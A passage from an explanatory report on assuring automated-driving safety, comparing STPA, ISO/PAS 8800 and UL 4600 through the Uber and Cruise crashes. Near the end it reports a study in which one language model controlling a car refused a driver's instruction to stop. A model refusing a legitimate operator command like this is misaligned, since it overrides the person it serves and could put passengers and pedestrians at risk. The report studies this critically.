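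This is the clearest example from either crash of a safeguard that works with poor perception, because registering an impact is far easier than finding a person. But Cruise designed the pull-over to get a car out of active traffic, and a car that stops in a lane at night may be hit from behind. On a city street with a 25 mph limit, that risk seems small compared with driving over someone a second time. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) points out that the harm came from a manoeuvre meant to make the car safer, as also happened with the A320's thrust-reverser rule.

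An analyst using STPA would have had a good chance of finding this hazard in advance by asking when a pull-over would be dangerous. One answer is "the car moves off after a collision while a person is underneath it", which STPA classes as an unsafe control action of the "given" type. It would have been much harder to anticipate the raised leg that led the car to misjudge the impact location, but the constraint against moving off with a person underneath does not depend on anyone having foreseen the leg.

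### Feedback that did not arrive

People at Cruise also had outdated or incomplete information. Cruise staff in Arizona monitored its cars remotely. According to an interviewer's notes in the Cruise filing, one of them described seeing the woman thrown onto the bonnet and hearing the bumps, and another saw the car already pulling over. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* concludes that this team seems to have known of the dragging almost immediately, while the company's crisis team had to work it out for itself early the next morning.

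More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met the regulators on 3 October, but its representatives did not mention it in those first meetings. They relied on the full video to show it, but in three of the meetings a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video properly. California's motor vehicle department said it learned of the dragging from another agency, and it suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October. In STAMP's terms, the feedback the regulator received from Cruise had left out the most serious part of the accident.

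The evidence about Cruise is weaker than the evidence about Uber. An independent agency investigated the Tempe crash, whereas Cruise paid for both investigations in its filing. Smith (2024) notes that the law firm Quinn Emanuel represented both Cruise and its owner, General Motors, and that the firm's report contains nothing about GM's internal discussions. Exponent relied on data from Cruise and did not examine the company's wider safety practices. The reported times and speeds are therefore more reliable than any conclusion drawn from the lack of information on how Cruise had tested its collision response before October 2023.

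### Why both explanations nearly always work

In both cases, either a change to perception or a change to control would have prevented most of the harm, except in the robotaxi's first impact, where control mattered more. These crashes are weak evidence of how often each kind of failure occurs, because a car with several layers of protection crashes mainly when more than one layer fails at once. If a detector misses a pedestrian but the car is going slowly, or a safety driver brakes, nobody investigates. Investigators therefore see the crashes in which perception and the safeguards were both inadequate, even if perception errors are a thousand times more common on the road than bad rules, or the reverse.

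Constraints are also easy to name after a crash. "Slow down for any unidentified object near the car's path" would have saved the woman in Tempe, but it would also make a car brake for parked bicycles and blowing rubbish. Uber had this worry when it introduced the one-second pause. It later removed the pause and reported no increase in false alarms. That is encouraging, but by then its cars were testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, so the result is weak evidence of how many false alarms the same change would have caused at 45 mph in Tempe.

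The available figures are too coarse to separate the two causes. Uber's records list 37 other crashes and incidents in automated mode between September 2016 and March 2018. In 33 of them another vehicle hit Uber's, 25 times from behind. The NTSB does not say how many of the 25 followed a needless stop by the automated car, which would be a perception or control error, and how many were the fault of the driver behind. Cruise described the San Francisco accident as its first injury to a pedestrian in more than five million miles. One injury over that distance is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about one every 900,000 miles to one every 200 million, even without separating injuries by cause.

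In both crashes the software had some usable sign that something was there, which a better rule could have acted on. The Tempe car's radar and lidar detected the woman in her dark coat long before the cameras showed her, and the robotaxi's sensors had tracked the pedestrian for over half a minute before the Nissan hit her. Neither crash therefore tests the hardest case for a conventional approach, in which a detector reports nothing in many consecutive images.

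## ISO/PAS 8800 and the extension of automotive practice

Exponent's engineers found no hardware failure or software fault that contributed to the accident in San Francisco. ISO 26262, the car industry's main safety standard for electronics, requires developers to control both. Its companion, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise when nothing is faulty. In December 2024 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published a third document, ISO/PAS 8800, on applying both standards to AI. PAS stands for publicly available specification, a form ISO uses when an industry wants guidance before a full standard is ready. ISO/PAS 8800 is the closest the car industry has come to an official position on whether learned components need a separate safety paradigm.

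### Faults and insufficiencies

Under ISO 26262, developers rate each hazardous event on three HARA scales: severity (up to S3), exposure (E1 to E4) and controllability (up to C3, which means the driver can hardly do anything). The combination gives an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D, or the label QM (quality management), which means ordinary quality control is enough. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the table for combining the ratings. The table gives the same result as adding the three numbers, with a sum of ten giving ASIL D, nine C, eight B, seven A and anything lower QM.

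If the hypothetical car does not brake for a pedestrian, it may kill her (S3). A car in town encounters pedestrians all the time (E4), and the supervisor cannot stop it in time once he notices the failure (C3). These ratings add up to ten, so the braking function gets the highest integrity level, D. If the analysts had wrongly assumed that the supervisor could easily step in (C1), they would have rated the same hazard only B.

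Developers then pass safety requirements down from the vehicle to its hardware and software and test each part against its requirements. This suits the braking controller because a reviewer can point to the lines of code that command full braking at 16.2 m, and a tester can test it with pedestrians at 16.1 m, 16.2 m and 16.3 m.

ISO 21448, usually known as SOTIF ("safety of the intended functionality"), covers hazards caused by functional insufficiencies (Simkin, 2021). These are inadequate specifications, for the whole vehicle or one of its parts, and inadequate performance by a part. The standard also covers misuse that developers can foresee. A missed pedestrian can therefore fall under ISO 21448 or ISO 26262, depending on the cause.

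| Why the car does not brake for the woman | Standard | Type of cause |
|---|---|---|
| A wire in the camera has broken | ISO 26262 | Random hardware fault |
| A programmer has mixed up metres and feet | ISO 26262 | Systematic fault |
| The detector works as built but does not recognise her in her coat | ISO 21448 | Performance insufficiency |
| The specification makes the controller wait for three reports | ISO 21448 | Insufficient specification |
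| The supervisor, who should have braked, is watching television | ISO 21448 | Foreseeable misuse |

So the automotive industry already had a name for the case that did not fit well into Leveson's distinction between failures and flawed requirements. When the detector misses the woman in the dark coat, the miss is a performance insufficiency, and her dark coat at dusk is the triggering condition.

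ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 can lead to different requirements for the same component. Abbaspour and colleagues at the chip maker Qualcomm analysed a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. In their scenario, the perception software mistakes an ordinary road beside a motorway for the motorway itself. The driver accepts the offer to go hands-free, and the car leaves its lane and hits something. They rated this S2 for severity, E2 for exposure and C2 for controllability, a total of six, which gives QM under ISO 26262. They noted that it was not safety-relevant because the driver was responsible. With the same severity and controllability ratings, ISO 21448 still requires developers to assess the remaining risk. A team that stopped at QM would have given the software no special attention.

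### What the third document adds

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), applies to safety-related systems with AI in series-production road vehicles other than mopeds, and it concentrates on machine learning. Its introduction describes a framework that "tailors or extends" the two older standards. Developers adapt parts of ISO 26262 to deal with malfunctions of an AI system, and extend ISO 21448 to deal with its insufficiencies. Hazard analysis and risk analysis are out of scope. Developers carry these out under the older standards, or under a separate document for automated driving, and use the resulting requirements as inputs to ISO/PAS 8800.

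*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) explains that ISO/PAS 8800 covers the trained model and the AI system around it, while ISO 26262 still covers the vehicle function as a whole and any conventional part. In the invented car, the detector's weights therefore fall under ISO/PAS 8800 and the braking controller under ISO 26262. The program that resizes camera images for the network also falls under ISO 26262, even though it is part of the AI system. ISO 21448 applies as well because the detector depends on a camera.

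The introduction to ISO/PAS 8800 states that "it is not possible to provide detailed requirements" that would bring the remaining risk down to an acceptable level, because AI has so many uses and changes so quickly. Developers must instead build an assurance argument, a safety case for the AI part, for their own project. Skoglund and colleagues could take test methods for a conventional monitor straight from the tables in ISO 26262, but developers of a learned model have to choose the methods themselves and argue that their choice is good enough.

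### The 16.2 m requirement in the AI safety lifecycle

*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), a worked example written for the standards body BSI, follows a stop-sign detector through the main phases of the lifecycle. Richard Hawkins is a safety-case specialist at York who sits on the British committee that mirrors ISO's. The example is one expert's illustration, and it takes its data criteria from York's AMLAS procedure. The same phases can be applied to the invented car's requirement that its detector report every pedestrian in the path by 16.2 m.

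#### From a distance to an error rate

Developers begin by defining the input space, which covers the conditions in which the detector must work and the format of the images it receives. For the invented car, this might be dry town streets at up to 50 km/h, by day and at dusk, with ten images a second.

Next, Hawkins makes the requirement measurable, starting from the number of missed stop signs that a safety analysis permits per 1,000 miles. He converts this into the probability of missing any one sign, and then, since the camera takes many images of each sign, into a requirement per image. The detector must find the sign in 95% of images that contain one within 80 m. Hawkins doesn't state how many missed signs are permissible, so readers can't check whether the 95% follows.

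The conversion is difficult because misses may not be independent. Suppose the analysis for the invented car allows one pedestrian in a million to go unreported. If misses were independent, the detector could have a 44% chance of missing a pedestrian in each of its 17 images and still meet the target, because 0.44¹⁷ is about one in a million. But misses caused by something like a dark coat repeat from image to image, and a detector can meet a requirement on the share of images with a correct detection despite them. Hawkins's requirement has this gap, since a detector that never recognised one in every 20 stop signs but found the other 19 in every image would score about 95%.

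ISO/PAS 8800 does give reviewers a way to object, because developers must justify that the refined requirements achieve the original one. Developers could not honestly do so here with a share of images alone. They would need a limit on the share of pedestrians the detector misses altogether. To support a limit of one in a million with 95% confidence, they would have to test about three million pedestrians without a complete miss.

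False reports also need a limit. Hawkins's second requirement apparently allows them in up to 1% of images without a stop sign. At ten images a second, a pedestrian detector with that rate would report somebody who isn't there about every ten seconds. The designers of the hypothetical car decided to brake on the first report, so they would have to require a far lower rate or go back to waiting for confirmation.

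Hawkins then combines his requirements into one score, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This standard measure rises when a detector finds objects and places them accurately, and falls when it makes false reports. The developers have to show that a detector with this score also meets the separate requirements. This is the difficult part, because a good result on one requirement can hide a poor result on another. The score must also hold across listed conditions, such as rain, fog, glare and partly hidden signs.

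#### Images of pedestrians

ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to analyse their data for gaps that could lead to a breach of a safety requirement, and to trace each data requirement back to a safety requirement. For the invented car, a requirement for photographs of people in dark coats at dusk would trace back to the 16.2 m requirement. If those photographs were missing, an auditor could ask why. An auditor has no obvious basis for asking this under ISO 26262, so these data requirements are the largest practical change for the invented car.

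Completeness, one of the AMLAS criteria that Hawkins adopts, quickly becomes impractical. His simplified list has six features with three or four levels each, such as none, low, medium and high for rain, which makes 1,728 combinations. He asks for images of every viable one. His data set has about 52,000 images, or 30 per combination. With 43 types of road sign, that is less than one image of each type per combination, even before he sets aside a fifth of the images for testing. He finds too few images with heavy rain and adds synthetic ones. Some combinations may not be viable, but a list for pedestrians would also need clothing, posture and height.

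His example also depends heavily on judgement. The images come from German roads and a different camera, while the car is meant for Britain. Hawkins removes the signs that Britain does not use and accepts the camera because its performance is comparable. Both decisions are reasonable for stop signs, but whether pedestrians photographed in one country represent those in another is harder to judge and cannot be answered from the criteria.

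#### Tests, and a report back to the designers

People who did not build the model assemble the data for the final test, and Hawkins has them include cases that human drivers find difficult or that troubled earlier automated systems. ISO/PAS 8800 also adopts test methods from ISO 26262, including boundary value analysis. A tester can apply this to the distance by photographing people at 16 m and 17 m, but not to the word "pedestrian", which has no exact boundary.

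Developers must also compare the computers on which they built the model with the one in the car. If the detector takes 0.05 s per image in the laboratory and 0.2 s in the car, its report arrives when the woman is 14.1 m away instead of 16.2 m, and the car hits her at about 21 km/h. Testing the complete car should reveal this problem, but a score on test images would not. Developers also have to confirm that the original requirement holds once the detector is part of the vehicle.

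The best feature of the lifecycle is that developers must tell the designers of the surrounding system if the detector does not fully meet its requirements, or meets them only in some conditions. For example, if tests show that at dusk the detector reports people in dark coats only within 11 m, the designers can limit the car's speed at dusk to about 40 km/h, from which it can stop in that distance. In STAMP's terms, this reporting is feedback to a controller, the design team. It depends on car makers and suppliers sharing information that they tend to keep to themselves.

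#### The argument and the years on the road

The assurance argument is developed alongside the other work, and *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) describes it as an activity that spans the system's whole life. Hawkins adds a fragment of the argument in each phase, so that by the end a chain of claims should connect the 16.2 m requirement with its refined versions, the data, the choice of model and the test results. The diagram then shows which claims lack evidence, but it can't reveal a condition that nobody thought of.

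Monitoring in operation is supposed to find those conditions. ISO's contents list includes collecting field data, evaluating risks found on the road, retraining, and periodically re-evaluating the assurance argument. Abbaspour and colleagues add that a modified AI system needs fresh approval before it returns to service. Fresh approval matters because retraining can change any of the weights. A detector retrained to recognise dark coats may become worse at recognising wheelchairs, and the old test results can't rule this out.

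A detector can't log a pedestrian it missed, so the manufacturer needs other evidence of the miss, such as the supervisor braking when the detector had reported nobody. In a car without a supervisor, that evidence would have to come from another sensor or a complaint.

### Where STPA fits

ISO 21448 suggests STPA for finding triggering conditions, but Graubohm and colleagues tested this suggestion and found that STPA needed an extra step. ISO/PAS 8800 includes a worked STAMP and STPA example in an annex. In the final draft of August 2024, the example covers STPA's four steps and then safety measures. The annex is informative, so it contains no requirements, and it fills about five of the document's 172 pages, compared with about 16 for the clause on data.

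Abbaspour and colleagues list STPA among six methods for analysing AI systems, along with fault trees, FMEA and HAZOP. Developers may therefore use STPA, but they may equally choose the methods that Leveson wants to replace. The placement is also odd, because STPA starts from losses and hazards, and ISO leaves hazard analysis to the other standards. A developer who uses STPA here already has the hazards and is looking for causes of errors in the AI system. The handbook's prompts helped least with that step in the case of the woman in the dark coat. STPA would probably be more useful earlier, in the vehicle-level analysis, where the 16.2 m came from.

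### Old analysis, new evidence

ISO/PAS 8800 largely follows the conventional view that the same hazard analysis applies to learned components. It refers developers to existing standards for hazard analysis and adds no AI-specific version. It does add a separate safety analysis of the AI system, aimed mainly at insufficiencies, and another of the data. These analyses extend the search for causes into development, much as DeepSTPA does, but without control loops for the network's layers.

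ISO/PAS 8800 generally requires more evidence for machine-learned components than ISO 26262 does. Developers must provide evidence about data, training, the software tools they used and the model's behaviour on the road, and one annex describes the gaps that machine learning leaves in ISO 26262. However, ISO accepts that ISO 26262 alone is sufficient for some AI technology. Whether more evidence is needed therefore depends on the technology and how well existing standards can show that it is safe. A small model whose behaviour engineers can fully check may count as ordinary software, while a pedestrian detector does not.

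ISO/PAS 8800 only partly supports the claim about standards. ISO evidently thought the existing standards needed a supplement, since it published one. But ISO/PAS 8800 can't be used by itself, because it has no hazard analysis and leaves hardware faults and conventional code to ISO 26262. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) calls the older standards "no longer sufficient" for the risks of AI, and in the same passage describes the new lifecycle as aligned with the old one. Both descriptions are right, since the framework extends the older standards, most of all in its treatment of evidence.

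Some engineers would narrow the difference in evidence as well. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) builds on ISO/PAS 8800 but reports that its statistical methods apply largely regardless of the technology, with extra care for problems peculiar to learning, such as a model that fits its training data too closely. This is a fair point about counting errors, since radars also miss some objects and engineers estimated such rates long before neural networks. However, it doesn't help engineers decide which images to count errors on.

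### Use and criticism since publication

Skoglund and colleagues, at the Swedish research institute RISE, applied ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 together to a learned component that estimates the charge left in an electric car's battery. A wrong estimate can lead to overcharging and, at worst, to a battery that overheats uncontrollably. They added a conventional monitor that measures voltage and temperature and can block an estimate that would lead to such overheating. The monitor falls under ISO 26262, and the developers can test it with familiar methods.

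The case shows that the two documents work well together when a simple device can sense the danger. The monitor covers only some of the errors, however, so the model still has its own safety requirements, including ones for estimates that are slightly off or stuck at a plausible value. These error types come from the ISO 26262 list for sensors, which fits because a charge estimate is a single number. A detector that reports an empty road when a woman is crossing it also gives a plausible answer, but measuring a voltage cannot reveal that error.

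Abbaspour and colleagues show how developers have to supply their own numerical limits. They derive requirements for software that decides whether a car is inside the area where it may drive itself. One requirement is that at least 99% of its decisions are correct, with no more than one false decision in ten hours. The software calculates its confidence at least five times a second. If each calculation counts as a decision, ten hours contain at least 180,000 of them, and 99% accuracy would allow at least 1,800 errors instead of one. They present the figures only as a proof of concept, and they may mean different things by the two limits. But ISO/PAS 8800 has no detailed requirement that a developer could use to choose between them.

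ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that somebody has already divided the risk allowed for the whole vehicle into measurable targets for the AI component. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* argues that this has not been done for level 3 systems, which drive themselves but may hand over to a person. The criticism is serious because the rest of the lifecycle depends on those targets. STPA gave the invented car its 16.2 m, but the limit of one pedestrian in a million had to come from elsewhere.

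Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026), at York and Jaguar Land Rover, raise a different objection in *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*. They examine proposals to let a language model control a car in response to the driver's spoken commands. A car maker that buys such a model has no say over its training data and usually can't inspect it, so the company can hardly follow a lifecycle that starts with data requirements. They also find that ISO/PAS 8800 gives only a few short sections to value alignment, meaning that the system behaves as people intend.

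Their experiment used 30 spoken commands with four models and an existing open-source system. Some models answered in under 0.1 s, but others took many seconds, which is too slow for steering or braking. One model refused an instruction to stop. The researchers meant to show that such errors exist, and their test can't measure how often they occur. They treat slow answers, a familiar engineering problem, under ISO 21448. The refusal is harder to classify because the model was working and could understand the instruction. They conclude that the measures available under ISO/PAS 8800 are still incomplete for this use.

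In June 2026 ISO listed the specification as published and "to be revised". According to AcademicJobs' online profile *Simon Burton*, he convenes the working group responsible for it and led the development of the first edition. Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025), in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, describe gaps that engineers must close before they can have as much confidence in autonomous AI systems as in conventional safety-critical ones. They propose extensions to conventional assurance that, according to the abstract, should go "some way" towards reducing those gaps.

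## UL 4600 and the safety case for driverless vehicles

ISO/PAS 8800 deals only with the AI in a vehicle, while UL 4600 covers the whole vehicle and assumes that nobody is supervising the driving. Underwriters Laboratories (UL), a US organisation that writes safety standards for products, published UL 4600 on 1 April 2020 and revised it in 2022. The current third edition, published in March 2023, added driverless trucks to the scope, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023).

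UL 4600 sets out what a safety case for a driverless vehicle has to contain. Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* explains that its 281 pages deal with the quality of a company's safety argument. "We're not standardizing the product," Philip Koopman, who led the standard's development with UL, told the magazine. Koopman does not think tests and experience alone are enough reason to trust a vehicle.

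### Claims, arguments and evidence

European regulators used to check whether companies had followed prescriptive codes. By 2003, many instead required companies to argue that their systems were acceptably safe (Kelly, 2003). *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) traces this approach to disasters such as the Windscale reactor fire of 1957 and the loss of the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988.

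A claim is a statement that may turn out to be false, such as "the detector reports pedestrians by 16.2 m". The evidence for it might be a set of test results. The argument is the reasoning from the evidence to the claim, and it rests on what the philosopher Stephen Toulmin called a warrant. For the detector, the warrant is that the pedestrians in the test resemble the ones on the road. If the warrant is wrong, the claim can be false even when the test results are accurate.

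In Kelly's method for building such an argument, engineers state the top claim, define its terms, choose a way to break it into smaller claims, and repeat this until evidence can support each claim directly. Hawkins illustrates the method with an insulin pump. The top claim is that the pump is "adequately safe for routine use". He defines "adequately safe" as having reduced every risk as far as reasonably practicable, then splits the claim by hazard into low blood sugar, high blood sugar, and infection. Engineers often draw the result as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), with the top claim at the root and the evidence at the leaves.

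Hawkins distinguishes two ways to challenge an argument. A rebuttal is evidence that the claim is false, such as a track test in which the detector missed a person. An undercutting challenge weakens the support for the claim without showing that it is false. For example, if the developers took their test images on the same streets as their training images, the detector may still be good enough, but the test does not show that it is. He also wants developers to keep claims about the system separate from claims about the quality of the work, such as the competence of the staff, because mixing them makes it hard to find the reasons for thinking the system is safe.

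### What the case must cover

According to UL, UL 4600 is technology neutral and leaves the design process to the developer. The first edition, UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), contains long lists of topics, called prompts, for the safety case to address. Some prompts are mandatory, and developers may skip others if they give a reason.

The developer has to define the operational design domain, which is the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the vehicle may drive itself, and evaluate the hazards across it. The invented car's domain is dry town streets, so a prompt about weather would lead its designers to ask what happens if rain starts during a journey. The car then needs 28.3 m to stop instead of 16.2 m. With no supervisor to take over, it has to slow down or park by itself. The developer chooses the method for finding hazards, which could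 be STPA.

For machine learning, AI-VNV's online summary, *UL 4600*, lists training data quality, label accuracy and data set management. The developer must also argue that learned functions cope with variation in their inputs, and that the perception software's object categories cover what the vehicle will meet. The second requirement would have been relevant to Uber, whose software had no provision for a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. In the second edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2022), the committee revised the requirements for sensors and for object tracking, the function that discarded the woman's past positions in Tempe.

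The safety case covers the vehicle, the company's safety culture, maintenance and what happens on the road. Developers tie field measurements, called safety performance indicators, to particular claims and set a threshold for each. If a measurement crosses its threshold, the claim is in doubt and the developer has to revisit the argument. In Leveson's terms, this is feedback that corrects a process model, here the company's beliefs about its cars.

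Under UL 4600, the developer keeps checking its own safety case, and an independent assessor also examines it. The second edition calls the developer's check self-assessment instead of self-audit. Because the standard is voluntary, no regulator appoints the independent assessor, who judges whether the argument and evidence are sound. UL says that the standard contains no pass/fail criteria for safety and doesn't cover acceptable levels of risk or road testing, so two companies could both conform while accepting quite different risks to pedestrians.

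### The pedestrian branch

Suppose the hypothetical car no longer has a supervisor, and its designers build a safety case for it. The top claim is that the car is acceptably safe when driving itself on dry town streets at up to 50 km/h. One branch below that claim concerns collisions with pedestrians, and the designers can use the causal scenarios from STPA to divide it.

| Claim | Evidence | Possible challenge |
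|---|---|---|
| The car never goes faster than it can stop within the space it can see | Calculations, and track tests with dummies behind parked vans | The car may misjudge how much a van hides |
| The detector fails to report at most one pedestrian in a million by 16.2 m | A test on three million pedestrians with no such failure, and records of the training data | The pedestrians in the test may differ from those on these streets |
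| The controller commands full braking on the first report | Code review, and tests on either side of 16.2 m | A software update may restore the rule of waiting for three reports |
| The brakes take hold within 0.3 s and slow the car at 8 m/s² | Brake tests, and a check that the car refuses to drive in the wet | Worn tyres, or oil on a dry road |
| After any impact, the car stays put until a person has checked underneath | Tests with dummies, and records from remote staff | The link to the remote staff may fail |

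The car stops in time only if the first four claims all hold. If the designers allow each claim to fail for one pedestrian in a million, the combined failure rate is at most four in a million, whether or not the failures are independent. The designers would need independence only if they relied on a radar to find the people the camera misses.

At this rate, a fleet of 1,000 cars, each meeting one pedestrian a day in its path, could fail to stop in time about once every 250 days. UL 4600 does not specify whether that is acceptable, so the designers have to choose a limit, state it as part of the top claim and defend it.

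The second row is the hardest to support because its warrant requires an assessor to judge whether three million photographed pedestrians represent the ones the fleet will meet, including those whose appearance nobody thought to list. A prompt that mentions unusual clothing would lead the designers to consider dark coats sooner than the STPA handbook did. Prompts cannot help with conditions that neither the designers nor the prompt writers knew about.

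Field data can show that a warrant is wrong. If the claim about the detector is true, the fleet should miss a pedestrian completely about once in 1,000 days. Suppose the company compares the camera's reports with radar records and complaints, and finds two such misses in the first 100 days. The chance of two or more would be about one in 200 if the claim were true, so the company should treat it as false and restrict the cars until it finds out why. The count is also a minimum, because some misses leave no trace in the records. But this check works only after the cars are on the road, so pedestrians are put at risk before the error is found.

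### Use by companies and legislators

Companies seldom publish their full safety cases, so outsiders have little evidence of how well they follow UL 4600. Engineers are using the standard alongside other documents. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL4600 & ISO5083* (2026) combines it with ISO's document on automated driving to cover everything from the definition of the automated feature to the criteria for accepting risk. The paper also argues that a safety case still needs rigorous processes and the usual deliverables, so a company that follows this approach does not use the freedom of UL 4600 to skip established practice.

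Koopman's *UL 4600 Guidebook Sample* (2022) presents the standard as a way to check whether a safety case is complete and correct, and applies it to any vehicle whose driver may look away from the road. That scope is wider than the one stated in the third edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), which assumes that nobody supervises the driving or has to step in.

Legislators have shown more interest in the safety case than in UL 4600 itself. UL Standards & Engagement reports that a US bill, the BUILD America 250 Act, would create the first federal framework for driverless commercial trucks that cross state lines. Manufacturers would have to establish a safety case showing that a truck with an automated driving system is at least as safe as one without. UL Standards & Engagement recommends UL 4600 for this purpose, but it also publishes the standard, so its view is not independent.

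The bill would set the limit that UL 4600 leaves open, but it would be hard to show by driving that trucks meet it. If human-driven trucks have one fatal crash per 100 million miles, a company would need about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95% confidence that driverless trucks do no worse. A fleet of 1,000 trucks, each driving 100,000 miles a year, would take three years to cover that distance, and a major software update during that time would weaken the evidence from earlier miles. Manufacturers would therefore have to rely mostly on argument, so it matters how good safety cases are.

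### Leveson's objection

Leveson has been one of the best-known critics of safety cases for more than a decade. *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011) limits the term to an argument for why a system is safe. In a 2014 message to a mailing list for safety engineers, in the thread *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, she added that she does not mean a final report on work done under prescriptive rules. The safety case that UL 4600 requires clearly fits her definition.

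Hawkins groups the problems she raises into three kinds. The first is confirmation bias, since people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for supporting evidence and overlook contrary evidence. The second is assurance after the fact, when engineers write the safety case for a finished design that would be expensive to change. The third is paperwork. In testimony on offshore drilling, published as the MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry*, Leveson described a "Paperwork Culture", in which staff write elaborate arguments for safety but do little to make systems safe.

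Leveson's main example is a British Nimrod aircraft lost over Afghanistan in 2006. Charles Haddon-Cave's inquiry found that its safety case had missed the key dangers and was "virtually worthless as a safety tool". Leveson cites the safety case as a contributor to the accident, while Hawkins quotes the inquiry's finding that the aircraft would not have been lost if people had prepared the safety case with proper care. Both readings are fair. The inquiry showed that a bad safety case can reassure people who ought to be worried, which is a serious risk for any company with a launch date, but it did not compare safety cases with another method.

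Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who defend safety cases, reject the premise that developers write them only at the end of a project, but they regard the risk of confirmation bias as credible. Hawkins proposes that developers look for challenges after each small step of the argument, before they break down the next claim. Chris Hobbs is less hopeful. In *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (2015), he reports research showing that it is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to produce a case free of the bias.

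Two features of UL 4600 should reduce the bias. Its prompts come from people outside the project, so a developer cannot simply forget an awkward topic, and an independent assessor reads the safety case. Koopman's own description of the standard's purpose is less reassuring. In Ansys' *UL4600 making the case*, he says it is designed to "let you know that you have done enough work on safety". Leveson would probably reply that engineers should look for what they have missed.

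How well a safety case resists confirmation bias depends largely on who challenges it. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* argues that British and Australian offshore regulators guard against this bias by challenging each case rigorously, and that Leveson gives their scrutiny too little weight. Wilkinson worked on the British scheme and was the main architect of the Australian regulator, so he knows the system well and has reason to defend it. UL 4600 does not yet have such a safeguard, because the developer can choose its assessor and does not have to convince any official. A law like the US bill would do more against confirmation bias than another list of prompts if it gave a regulator the power and staff to reject weak cases.

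Accident data do not settle whether safety cases make industries safer. Leveson wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson replies that she gives no source and that published North Sea data do not support her claim. But his figures begin in the late 1990s, several years after the British offshore safety case scheme started, so they cannot show whether it made the platforms safer. He also cites a 2003 literature review that found good evidence that the scheme improved the identification and control of hazards. Major accidents are rare and have many causes, and he concedes that researchers can hardly isolate the effect of the safety case.

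Leveson's alternative is to design safety in from the start. This is excellent advice for the braking controller, because an engineer can write the rule correctly before anyone builds a car. It only partly works for the detector. The designers can settle early what the speed limit and required distance will be and which images to collect, but nobody can tell whether the network recognises people in dark coats until it is trained. Learned components inevitably need some assurance after the fact, so the better protection is to start the safety case early and remain willing to change the car.

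Her method and the safety case are also compatible in practice. In *Combining GSN and STPA for Safety Arguments*, Hirata and Nadjm-Tehrani bring the results of STPA into a GSN argument. The table for the invented car uses STPA results in a similar way, and its entries are better because the analysts had already asked, as part of STPA, how each claim could fail.

### UL 4600 and ISO/PAS 8800 compared

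| | UL 4600 | ISO/PAS 8800 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | A whole vehicle that drives without supervision | The AI in a vehicle's safety-related systems |
| Form | Topics for the safety case, with the process left open | A lifecycle of phases, with an assurance argument alongside |
| Learned components | One topic among many | The main subject |
| Hazard analysis | Part of the safety case, by any suitable method | Done under other standards, which supply the requirements |
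| Evidence | Whatever supports the claims, including safety culture and field data | Data, training, tests and monitoring of the AI |
| Numerical limits on risk | None | None |

ISO/PAS 8800 prescribes a process and UL 4600 sets goals, but the difference is smaller than it looks. ISO/PAS 8800 divides the work into phases, but within them developers choose their own methods and justify the choice. UL 4600 leaves the phases open, but a developer who answered all its prompts would have to do most of the same work. The safety case was not new to the car industry either, since ISO 26262 already required one. An ISO 26262 safety case rests largely on evidence that developers followed the standard's steps, whereas a UL 4600 assessment focuses mainly on the argument itself.

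UL 4600 departs furthest from earlier practice in its treatment of the driver. Semiconductor Engineering's *UL 4600*, written before the standard was published, explains that driverless operation requires changes to safety measures that assume a driver is present. For example, nobody can argue for a lower integrity level under ISO 26262 on the grounds that the driver will step in. A driverless car with no learned components would need the same changes, so UL 4600 is weak evidence that machine learning needs its own standard. ISO/PAS 8800 is better evidence because ISO wrote it to fill gaps that AI leaves in the older standards.

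Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, divide conventional safety engineering into eight steps, from describing the system's surroundings to the final assurance case. They say that no modern aircraft accident has come from a failure to verify that a system met its safety requirements. They trace the accidents to requirements that did not cover the hazards, as in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, where the designers had not dealt with a fault in a single sensor. This supports Leveson's emphasis on requirements and UL 4600's focus on the whole vehicle. The US aviation regulator likewise certifies aircraft, engines and propellers but not software on its own.

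For learned components, however, Bloomfield and Rushby single out specification and verification as difficult, because engineers lack strong knowledge of how the component will behave in a particular case. ISO/PAS 8800 covers these steps in most detail. A maker of driverless cars has to address both the whole vehicle and its learned components, and can use the assurance argument from ISO/PAS 8800 as the detector's branch of a UL 4600 case. It must recheck that branch whenever it changes the braking controller, since the detector's 16.2 m figure depends on the controller's rules.

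## Whether the argument holds for language models and AI agents

In the invented car, the braking controller issues one command and the detector produces one kind of report, so analysts can list what each might do wrong even though nobody can interpret the detector's weights. A large language model produces text, which may be an answer, a plan or a computer program. An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as email or a command line, step by step until it finishes a task. Nobody can list in advance everything a general-purpose agent might do. If hazard analysis needs such a list, the claim that the same analysis applies to learned components fails for these agents.

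### Language models with a narrow job

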